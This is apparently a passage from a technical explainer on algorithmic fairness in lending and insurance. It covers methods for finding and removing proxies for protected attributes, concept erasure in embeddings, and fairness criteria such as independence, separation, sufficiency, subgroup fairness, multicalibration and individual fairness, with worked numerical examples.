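Linear regression adds up weighted features, $\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$, and has no obvious internal parts. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, allow a part to contain any fraction of each term:

$$C = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

The association between a part $C$ of the model and the protected attribute is their squared correlation, and the influence of $C$ is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output $\hat{Y}$. A model has infinitely many such parts, but searching them for proxies is a geometric problem closely related to one that standard software solves quickly. An approximate version of the search runs in under a second and never misses a proxy, though it can flag parts that aren't proxies.

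Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which directly measured race. The strongest association between any single variable and racial make-up was 0.73. Their search for proxies found a combination of 58 variables with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another part of the model had an influence of 14.5. It varied far more than the model's final output because other terms cancelled most of it out, so an analyst who looked only at the output would have missed it.

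Yeom and colleagues also examined the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. In the model they tested, no part whose association with race was 0.04 or more had an influence above 0.05. This is only partly reassuring, because they had no access to the real model and tested a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores.

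### Splitting a price into direct and proxy effects

These searches report that a proxy exists without saying what it costs anyone. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, put a price on it for insurance. Let $\mu(x,s)$ be the expected claims of a customer with features $x$ in group $s$, where $s$ is 0 or 1, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that such a customer belongs to group 1. An insurer that doesn't use group membership charges the average of $\mu(x,0)$ and $\mu(x,1)$, weighted by how likely each group is. If feature $x_i$ rises slightly, this price changes at the rate

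$$\underbrace{(1-h)\frac{\partial \mu(x,0)}{\partial x_i} + h\,\frac{\partial \mu(x,1)}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl(\mu(x,1)-\mu(x,0)\bigr)}_{\text{proxy effect}}.$$

The direct effect is the change in expected claims within each group. The proxy effect arises because the feature changes the odds of belonging to group 1. It is zero if the feature carries no information about the group or if the groups have the same expected claims.

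The same split applies to the side of the river in the lending example. In the version where the side also matters within each group, the probability of belonging to A is 20% in the south and 80% in the north, and members of A repay 9 percentage points more often than others on the same side. The proxy effect is therefore 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points. The direct effect is 10 points, so the full gap is 15.4 points.

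Abootalebi and colleagues applied the measure to gender in two insurance datasets. In a motor portfolio, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than men's, and older customers were slightly less likely to be women, so age raised prices a little through its link to gender. The direct effect of age was much larger, and it remained larger even when the researchers made the link between age and gender ten times steeper, which made the proxy effect about ten times larger.

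The second dataset had eleven categorical features, which the researchers changed one at a time for 1,000 customers. The median price change was 9.6% of the average premium through the direct route and 0.24% through the proxy route. A classifier predicted gender from these features with an AUC of 0.620, almost the same as for group membership in the lending example. Proxy capacity was therefore noticeable but had little effect on prices, partly because women's expected claims were only 7.7% higher than men's. These results are for gender in two portfolios, and Abootalebi and colleagues cite other work that found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in motor insurance.

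### Testing a single decision

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic instead of statistics to determine whether a particular decision depended on a proxy. They define an explanation as a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. They count an explanation as proxy discrimination if every real person with those features belongs to the same group. They consider the decision biased if every explanation for it either is of this kind or includes the protected attribute.

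Sonna and Grastien give an example from a simplified German credit dataset, in which the model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. Part of the explanation is that he is single and wants to buy a car. No single woman in the data wants to buy a car, so the explanation fits only men. But single women do buy cars, so the finding depends on a gap in one dataset that the method treats as a fact about the world. Sonna and Grastien also find that the model gives the same good rating to women with a matching set of features, so they call the decision biased but fair. They present the method as a proof of concept.

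### Thresholds, credit scores and combinations

Each of the statistical tests needs a cut-off, and the choice can decide the result. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either of their thresholds much above 0.05. The bank's score in the lending example counts as a proxy at that level, because its squared correlation with group membership is 0.067 and its influence is 1 (it is the model's whole output). Sharma's test does not count it as a proxy even at a low cut-off of $b = 3$, because its largest Bayes factor is 2. In Californian census data, Sharma found that lacking a high-school diploma was a proxy for belonging to "some other race" at $b = 3$, with a group share of at least 29% against a threshold of 28%. At $b = 19$ the threshold would have been 72%. US regulators have not set a cut-off for lenders, and Weerts and colleagues read the European case law on direct discrimination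 as requiring a link that is close to certain.

A lower threshold also flags features that most people think a lender should use. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, following Barocas and Selbst, that criteria relevant to a sound decision sometimes also reliably reveal group membership. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but fair lending practice accepts them. Sharma suggests using the Bayes factors of these accepted features as reference points for setting $b$. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but it can't show whether current practice is right.

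Datta and colleagues leave it to a person, whom they call an oracle, to judge whether a proxy use is acceptable. Acting as the oracle themselves, they accepted a model that used short study hours to predict poor grades, although study hours were a proxy for drinking. They were more worried about a model for contraceptive adverts in which education was a proxy for religion. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one feature in advance. In the Chicago model they exempted gang membership because it plausibly causes involvement in violence, and much of the proxy use disappeared from the results.

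Combinations of features are the hardest proxies to check for. Each of the 101 weak cues in the first section has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and would easily pass Sharma's test, although together they identify the group 98% of the time. Sharma accepts this limit and leaves combinations to tests of a model's outcomes. Checking every combination is impossible, since 90 features have more than $10^{27}$ subsets, and the more subsets an analyst tries, the more of them will look like proxies by chance. The search by Datta and colleagues can take exponential time on some models, and Yeom and colleagues' shortcut works only for linear models. Training a classifier on all the features at once avoids the search, but the lender can't tell from a high AUC which features to change.

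## How proxies are removed or neutralised

Lenders usually delete a feature flagged as a proxy. Other methods keep the feature but adjust it, replace all the features with new ones, or leave the features unchanged and correct the prediction.

### Dropping the feature

Deleting a proxy can make a model less accurate, and it may not stop the model from using proxies. When Datta and colleagues deleted a proxy and retrained their income model, the retrained model used a new one.

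Ceccon and colleagues tested deletion on two datasets by removing the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute. In the Adult data, where the other features predict marital status with an AUC of 0.99, removing that feature greatly reduced the gaps between groups in positive predictions and true positive rates. In Folktables, a newer collection of US census data whose features predict race with an AUC of only 0.68, doing so made almost no difference.

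The same study compared proxies with two other faults in training data: too few examples from the disadvantaged group, and labels that wrongly record its positive cases as negative. The researchers introduced these two faults into seven datasets, trained ordinary models and measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test data. Having too few examples had little effect, and even removing the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of eight tests. Wrong labels widened it much more. In the Adult data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and flipping all of them widened it to 55.

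Wrong labels did more damage when the proxies were stronger. The damage was greatest in datasets where the features recover the protected attribute with an AUC above 0.9. In the COMPAS data and Folktables, where the AUC for race is below 0.7, even flipping every positive label produced no significant change. A model with strong proxies can learn the bias in the labels and apply it only to the disadvantaged group, whereas a model with weak proxies can't tell the groups apart, so the true positive rate tends to fall for both. Deleting proxies can therefore narrow a gap caused by bad labels, but this may be partly because predictions get worse for the other group.

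### Adjusting the feature

Sharma proposes altering a proxy just enough that it no longer reveals which group a person belongs to. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long history also reveals that the person is old. A lender could cap the recorded length at ten years. The capped length would still distinguish new borrowers from established ones, but it would no longer identify the oldest borrowers.

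Sharma's adjuster learns such changes automatically. It takes an applicant's other features $x_o$ and computes a correction $g(x_o)$, which the lender adds to the proxy $x_p$:

$$x_{\text{adj}} = x_p + g(x_o).$$

Training looks for the function $g$ that minimises

$$M^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_{o,i})^2 .$$

$M$ is a smoothed version of the statistic from Sharma's proxy test, which is the largest share that the protected group makes up in any region of the feature. Smoothing counts each person partly towards neighbouring regions, so a small change in the correction produces a small change in $M$. Training requires this. The second term penalises large corrections, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The lender needs people's group membership to train the adjuster, but not to apply the adjuster to new applicants.

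On synthetic data, Sharma adjusted three features whose largest group shares ran from 83% to 95%. The adjusted versions had shares between 24% and 45%, well below the test's threshold. When the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy (measured by AUC) that the lender would have lost by deleting it. Sharma then adjusted education in the Californian census data, where it was a proxy for belonging to "some other race", in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000:

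| Version of the education feature | Largest group share | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network ($\lambda = 0.05$) | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Moderate random noise added | 26% | 0.0011 |
| Stronger random noise added | 20% | −0.0003 |

The adjuster easily outperforms random noise, but it doesn't remove any information from the dataset. The lending model receives both the adjusted feature and the other features from which the adjuster computed the correction. A flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original proxy, which may partly explain why accuracy holds up so well. Sharma's method aims only to stop a single feature, not a combination, from revealing the group. US law is also unsettled on whether lenders may use group membership this way while developing a model.

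### Hiding the attribute from an adversary

Fair representation learning tries to deal with combinations by replacing all the features at once. A neural network called an encoder turns each applicant's features into a new list of numbers, the representation. A second network predicts the target from the representation, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict group membership from it. They train against each other on the objective

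$$\min_{\text{encoder, predictor}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\bigl(\text{prediction loss} - \lambda \cdot \text{adversary's loss}\bigr).$$

As the adversary gets better at predicting the group, the encoder changes the representation to make that harder while keeping the information the predictor needs. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to hiding the group. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both groups, any model that uses only the representation will approve both groups at the same rate. The bank could then give the representation to another company without relying on that company to care about fairness.

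A representation can still contain information about the protected attribute even when the adversary fails to predict it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, point out that an adversary of limited power can enforce only approximate equality between the groups. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes adversarial removal as often incomplete and its training as sometimes unstable. A new classifier trained on the finished representation may find patterns that the adversary missed, so an auditor should train several, including some more powerful than the original adversary.

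### Erasing a direction from a model's internal vectors

Large models already turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that other programs can use as features. Concept erasure edits these embeddings without retraining the model that produced them. One widely used method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. (The proof assumes that a convex loss function measures the classifier's errors.) Erasing an attribute from linear classifiers therefore only requires making the means equal, which LEACE does in three steps:

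1. It "whitens" the embeddings, transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally.
2. It removes the direction along which the group means differ.
3. It reverses the whitening, so that the rest of the embedding looks much as it did before.

Written as a formula, with $W$ for the whitening, $W^{+}$ for its reversal and $P$ for the projection onto the offending direction, the edit is

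$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Of all the linear edits that make the means equal, this one changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance.

*LEACE* tested its method on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into embeddings. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession with 79.3% accuracy, and its true positive rates for women and men typically differed by 0.198. After LEACE erased gender, accuracy was 77.3% and the gap was 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This can happen because LEACE is only proven to make the mean embeddings of women and men equal overall. The means can still differ within a profession, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

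Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger problem. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 0 on some component, while half the other group has −1 and half has +1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear classifier can separate them, but a nonlinear one can by checking whether the value is 0. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that real embeddings behave in much the same way. The study applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute in each pair to be erased and the other as the task. On new photographs, a linear classifier recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of about 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

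Researchers disagree about how far nonlinear erasure can go. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can, in general, stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without damaging the embeddings, because in the worst case the attribute could be hidden in them as if encrypted. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open and proposes projecting the embeddings so that the groups' whole distributions match, instead of only their means. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) erases the attribute gradually and tracks how much usefulness the embeddings lose. The loss was smaller for embeddings from more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer few guarantees of complete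 erasure, and proposes one with guarantees.

### Averaging the attribute out of a price

Insurers can leave the features unchanged and correct the price instead. According to Abootalebi and colleagues, Lindholm and colleagues introduced this approach, called discrimination-free pricing, in 2022. Suppose the expected cost of insuring someone is 100, plus 100 if the person belongs to a protected group and 20 if the person lives in the north. Half the customers live in the north and half in the south. Members of the group make up 80% of customers in the north and 20% in the south.

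| Region | Expected cost, members | Expected cost, non-members | Blind price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 220 | 120 | 200 | 170 |
| South | 200 | 100 | 120 | 150 |

An insurer that ignores membership charges each region its average cost. In the north this is 0.8 × 220 + 0.2 × 120 = 200, and in the south it is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The regions differ by 80, although living in the north adds only 20 to anyone's costs. The other 60 arises because northerners are more likely to be members. In effect, the insurer weights the expected cost $\mu(x,d)$ for each membership $d$ by $P(d \mid x)$, its implicit guess about a customer with features $x$. The discrimination-free price replaces these weights with weights $P^*(d)$ that are the same for everyone:

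$$\mu^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

The usual choice for $P^*(d)$ is each group's share of all customers, which here is one half. The northern price becomes 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 120 = 170 and the southern price becomes 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so only the real regional difference of 20 remains.

Members still pay more than non-members on average, 166 against 154, because more of them live in the north. The method removes the insurer's guess about membership but does not equalise the groups' average prices, which insurance researchers treat as a separate aim. It also raises the price for members in the south from 120 to 150, because the blind insurer had assumed that most southerners were non-members.

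The new prices are also further from individual expected costs, with the average gap rising from 32 to 50. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study this trade-off for insurers that sort customers into price classes. When there are finitely many levels of expected cost, they find exactly how similar the classes can be in their mix of groups while everyone still pays their own expected cost. In the example there are four levels (100, 120, 200 and 220), and everyone at a given level is in the same group, so prices that matched expected costs exactly would sort people perfectly by group. Merging the classes would mix the groups, but some people would then pay more than their expected cost and others less.

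In the example, both sets of prices bring in 160 per customer, which covers the insurer's costs, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose membership adds 200 to costs in the north and still adds 100 in the south. The average cost is then 200, but weights of 50% give prices of 220 and 150, which bring in an average of only 185. The insurer could make up the shortfall by raising the weight on membership to 60%, which gives prices of 240 and 160 and an average of 200. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) mentions adjusting the weights for this purpose. It also notes that the formula is causally justified only if claims follow a particular causal pattern.

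The insurer needs membership data for at least some past customers to estimate $\mu(x,d)$, but it may not be allowed to collect that data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the case where the insurer has only a version of the attribute altered to protect privacy.

### What differing base rates rule out

Some limits apply to every method, however well it works. Zhao and Gordon prove one for predictions that are positive equally often in two groups, which any fully scrubbed representation guarantees. If the outcome is yes or no, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

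$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \ge |p_A - p_B|.$$

The proof can be shown with the lending example, in which half of group A and 35% of group B repay. If the bank approves a share $q$ of each group, its error rate in A must be at least $|0.50 - q|$, because approving more or fewer people than would repay makes at least that share of decisions wrong. Its error rate in B must be at least $|0.35 - q|$. Whatever $q$ is, the two error rates add up to at least 0.15, so at least one group must have an error rate of 7.5% or more.

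The bound rules out near-perfect prediction, but most real models are far from perfect. The bank in the example already misjudges 20% of each group, so the bound alone doesn't show that equal approval rates would make it less accurate. The bound is also weaker when the approval rates only have to be close. If they may differ by 5 percentage points, the minimum total error falls from 15 points to 10. The bound also counts both groups equally whatever their size, so a model can have a low overall error rate while making many mistakes about a small minority. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses equal error rates as an alternative goal, because a perfect predictor can meet it. The bank already meets this goal, although its approval rates are unequal.

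Smola and Smola (2026) prove a stronger result in *The Pokémon Theorem* for two groups with different base rates of a yes-or-no outcome. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, it carries no information about the outcome.

To see why, take any value of such a feature. Let $u$ be the share of repayers who have it and $v$ the share of defaulters. Both shares are the same in groups A and B, because the feature reveals nothing about the group among people with the same outcome. The share of group A with this value is then $0.5u + 0.5v$, and the share of group B is $0.35u + 0.65v$. These must also be equal, so $0.15(u - v) = 0$ and $u = v$. The value is as common among repayers as among defaulters, so it can't help the bank tell them apart.

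Smola and Smola describe this as the impossibility of fair feature learning, but the theorem requires both conditions, and a feature that meets only one can still be useful. Suppose half of each group has a guarantor. In group A, 60% of people with a guarantor repay and 40% of those without. In group B, the figures are 45% and 25%. Having a guarantor predicts repayment but reveals nothing about a person's group. It fails the second condition only because 60% of A's repayers have a guarantor and 64% of B's do. Few people would call it a proxy. The theorem does not rule out useful features for someone who wants only equal approval rates, or only equal treatment of people with the same outcome.

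The theorem also requires the distributions to match exactly, and Smola and Smola work out what happens when they only nearly match. For yes-or-no decisions, let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in approval rates between the groups, and let $\rho$ be the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. Then in each group

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

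The left side measures how well the decisions separate repayers from defaulters. In group A the bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, a difference of 0.6. To keep that difference, the bank must accept a total $\varepsilon + \rho$ of at least 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. Its actual total is 0.48. The bound therefore permits a much lower total, though the bank's data may not allow it to reach 0.09. In tests on three datasets, most representations from adversarial training and two related methods also fell well short of the bound, losing more predictive power than their level of fairness required.

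He and colleagues prove a similar result for linear erasure. When a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute are associated, an edit to the embeddings can make the group means equal either overall or among people with the same task outcome, but doing both removes the difference in means that linear classifiers need for the task.

They compared two ways of erasing an attribute, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing information about the tube across all patients with LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A modified version, which erased this information only among patients with the same diagnosis,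 reduced the AUC to 0.865.

Despite the extra loss, overall erasure gave no more protection than the modified version among patients with the same diagnosis. With either method, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of about 0.77. Overall erasure did make the tube harder to detect for an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.804 compared with 0.857 for the modified version. In the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the modified version's advantage was small and did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

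## Fairness criteria for groups, subgroups and individuals

Removing proxies changes a model's inputs, but most fairness criteria are conditions on its outputs. The usual criteria for groups depend only on each person's group, their actual outcome, and the score or decision they receive. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", because an auditor can check them without knowing the features or how the model works. In the lending example, the auditor needs only the table of 2,000 applicants.

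### Independence, separation and sufficiency

As before, $S$ is the group and $Y$ is the outcome. The score is $R$, and the decision is $\hat{Y}$, which is 1 for approval. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Independence, $R \perp S$, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions this means equal approval rates, and researchers usually call it demographic parity or statistical parity.

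Separation, $R \perp S \mid Y$, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same actual outcome. Equalized odds applies this requirement to decisions, so true positive rates and false positive rates must each be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but people who would default may have different chances.

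Sufficiency, $Y \perp S \mid R$, requires the outcome to be equally frequent in every group among people with the same score. Predictive parity applies the same idea only to the people the bank approves, so it requires equal positive predictive values. Calibration within groups is stricter than sufficiency, because the score must also be the right number:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, S = s) = r.$$

If the bank relabelled its two scores as 0.9 and 0.1, they would still satisfy sufficiency but would no longer be calibrated, because only four fifths of the people with a score of 0.9 repay.

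| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Approval rate | 50% | 25% | no |
| Separation | True positive rate | 80% | 57.1% | no |
| Separation | False positive rate | 20% | 7.7% | no |
| Sufficiency | Share who repay at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% | yes |
| Sufficiency | Share who repay at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | yes |

The same decisions therefore meet sufficiency and fail the other two criteria. The bank could correctly point out that a score means the same thing in both groups. A reliable borrower in group B could reply, also correctly, that people like her get a loan 57% of the time, while equally reliable people in group A get one 80% of the time. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of the three criteria.

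*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses weather forecasts to show how such a gap can arise even when the predictions are unbiased. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, as predicted. The mayor of the rainy city can still complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's equally sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

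Accuracy is also 80% in both groups, but a bank that refused everyone would be right about 65% of group B and only 50% of group A, so the model improves on that rule by less in B. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a fair score should be about equally informative for every group, with similar calibration and a similar ability to rank positives above negatives, which they measure by AUC. The bank's score has an AUC of 0.80 in group A and 0.75 in group B, so it is slightly less informative about B even though it is perfectly calibrated.

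### The four-fifths rule

US hiring guidelines from 1978 contain a rougher version of independence. According to the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. To pass, every group $s$ must satisfy

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = s)}{\max_{t} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = t)} \ge 0.8.$$

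The rule covers employment, but the calculation works for any decision, including lending. The bank's ratio is 25/50 = 0.5, so the bank fails. It could pass by approving 150 more members of group B, or by cutting approvals in group A from 500 to 312, though the cuts would help nobody in B.

The ratio of two selection rates can give a different impression from the gap between them. Selection rates of 50% and 45% pass with a ratio of 0.9, while rates of 10% and 5% fail with a ratio of 0.5, although the gap is five percentage points in both cases. An employer that accepts 98% of men and 90% of women passes easily, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

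The guidelines don't treat four fifths as a strict cut-off. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, an employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The rule may not last much longer, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.

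### Bad decisions that meet the criteria

Suppose the bank meets demographic parity by leaving its decisions about group A alone and approving 500 members of group B at random. Approval rates are now 50% in both groups, but on average only 175 of B's 500 borrowers repay, so 65% of them default, compared with 20% of A's. Even B's reliable members do worse than before, because 200 of them used to get loans and now an average of 175 do.

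Dwork and colleagues warn that a lender could do this on purpose, to build up a bad record for the group and justify refusing its members later. A careless lender could produce the same record. Hardt and colleagues add that it can also happen unintentionally when a model has too little training data on one group to tell its good applicants from its bad ones.

Equal opportunity has a similar weakness. If the bank approves a random 80% of group B, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. The false positive rate in B is also 80%, four times A's, so the bank lends to 520 people in B who will default. Equalized odds rules this out. However, a lottery that approves 40% of all applicants also meets it, since everyone has the same chance whatever their group or outcome. The lottery is a weaker objection, because many people would call it useless rather than unfair.

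A calibrated score can be too coarse to identify good applicants. Suppose the bank stops studying group B and gives all 1,000 of its members a score of 0.35. The score is calibrated because 35% of them repay. But with a threshold of 0.5, the bank now refuses everyone in B, including the 200 reliable borrowers it used to approve. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe how ordinary profit-seeking could lead to this, if a lender puts its effort into predicting repayment in the groups where it expects to earn more.

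Criteria for scores are also stricter than criteria for decisions at one threshold. Suppose half of group A and half of group B score above 0.5, but the high scorers in A all have 0.9 and those in B all have 0.6. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, but if it raises the threshold to 0.7, it still approves half of A and nobody in B.

Checking more criteria helps, but no finite list can cover every difference between groups. Smola and Smola prove that if the distributions of features differ between two groups, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria will violate some other criterion. The violation may be harmless, because their definition of a criterion includes any comparison of averages between the groups, even average height. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter.

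### Subgroups

Decisions can be fair by race and by sex but still exclude everyone of a particular race and sex. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The population is half Black and half white, and half men and half women, with race and sex independent. A model that approves only Black men and white women approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but no Black women or white men.

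That model also refuses every white man, which somebody would probably notice. When the four subgroups differ in size, the same thing can happen less conspicuously:

| Subgroup | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The approval rate is 40% for Black applicants, for white applicants, for men and for women, so an audit that compares approval rates by race and sex separately finds no disparity.

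Requiring parity for every possible subgroup isn't the answer. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect model of unfairness to the subgroup made up of exactly the people it misjudged. They therefore require fairness only for subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from the protected attributes, such as a combination of race, sex and age. For a subgroup $g$ that makes up a share $P(g)$ of the population, their version of parity is

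$$P(g)\cdot\bigl|P(\hat{Y} = 1) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid g)\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

In the table, Black women are 10% of applicants and their approval rate is 40 percentage points below average, which gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This exceeds a limit of $\gamma = 0.01$, but the complete exclusion of a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants would not, because it gives only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. Weighting by size keeps chance results in tiny samples from counting as violations, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection.

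Eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give an auditor 262,144 combinations to check. An auditor looking for a subgroup with an unusual approval rate is in effect looking for a simple rule that predicts the bank's decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that the two tasks are equally hard, which means that no fast method is likely to work on every dataset. In practice, though, standard learning methods often find such rules, so auditors can use them to search for these subgroups. On the communities and crime data, Kearns and colleagues trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across all subgroups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define.

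The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods, including adversarial training, often met their targets for single attributes but substantially violated them for intersections of attributes.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea to calibration. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection. The subgroups can overlap and need not be defined by protected attributes. Multicalibration prevents the bank from giving everyone in group B a score of 0.35, provided that the collection includes a subgroup that picks out B's good applicants.

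Their method starts from a crude score and corrects it repeatedly:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Choose a subgroup, and within it the people who currently have the same score. Call these people a cell.
3. Compare their score with the share of them who repay. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the score of everyone in the cell by the difference.
4. Repeat until no sufficiently large cell needs correcting.

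Suppose the 750 applicants whom the bank originally scored at 0.8 are the ones who save regularly, 500 of them in A and 250 in B. The collection consists of group A, group B and the savers. Group A needs no correction at first, because half of it repays. The loop then makes five corrections:

| Cell | People | Old score | Share who repay | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B at 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 35% | 0.35 |
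| Savers at 0.5 (all in A) | 500 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Savers at 0.35 (all in B) | 250 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Group A at 0.5 (non-savers) | 500 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Group B at 0.35 (non-savers) | 750 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.2 |

The loop's first correction produced the coarse score that hid B's good applicants, and checking the savers exposed the problem. The final scores are the bank's original ones, so the approval rates are still 50% and 25%. Multicalibration strengthens sufficiency but does not promote independence or separation.

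The loop has to stop because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. If a cell contains $n$ people and its scores are off by $\delta$ on average, shifting them by $\delta$ reduces the total squared error by $n\delta^2$. Here the total starts at 2,000 × 0.3² = 180, and the corrections reduce it by 22.5, 45, 50.6, 45 and 16.9, to zero. In general, the starting error is at most a quarter of the number of people. If the loop corrects only cells that hold at least 1% of people and are off by more than 5 percentage points, it can make at most 10,000 corrections.

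The third step is harder for a real lender, who sees only a sample of outcomes. Each correction affects which cells the loop checks next, so reusing the same data could make it fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this with a technique from privacy research. The loop submits its current guess for a cell and receives either confirmation that the guess is close enough or a slightly noisy answer, so the responses reveal little about any one person in the sample.

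Multicalibration reduces accuracy by almost nothing, because its corrections reduce error. A developer can run the loop on any existing model's scores, and if the scores change a lot, they have become more accurate. The guarantee depends heavily on the data. If group membership is the only feature, no subgroup separates B's reliable borrowers from the rest, and the best available score for all of them is 0.35. If the labels are biased, the loop calibrates the scores to those biased labels. In the worst case, searching a very large collection of subgroups is as hard as the auditing problem that Kearns and colleagues studied.

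### Individual fairness

Even a small subgroup is an average over people. Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on each pair of individuals instead: people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar decisions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the idea to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency. To state it exactly, someone must first supply a distance $d(x, y)$ between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose to 1 for people who are completely different. A model $M$ gives each person a probability of each possible decision, and it is individually fair if

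$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

for every pair. For a choice between approval and refusal, $D$ is simply the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their probabilities of repaying. In the lending example, these probabilities are 0.8 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, so a high scorer and a low scorer are 0.6 apart. The bank approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer, so their probabilities of approval differ by 1, which violates the condition. It could comply by approving all the high scorers and a random 40% of the low scorers. Any sharp threshold violates the condition when people on either side of it are close together.

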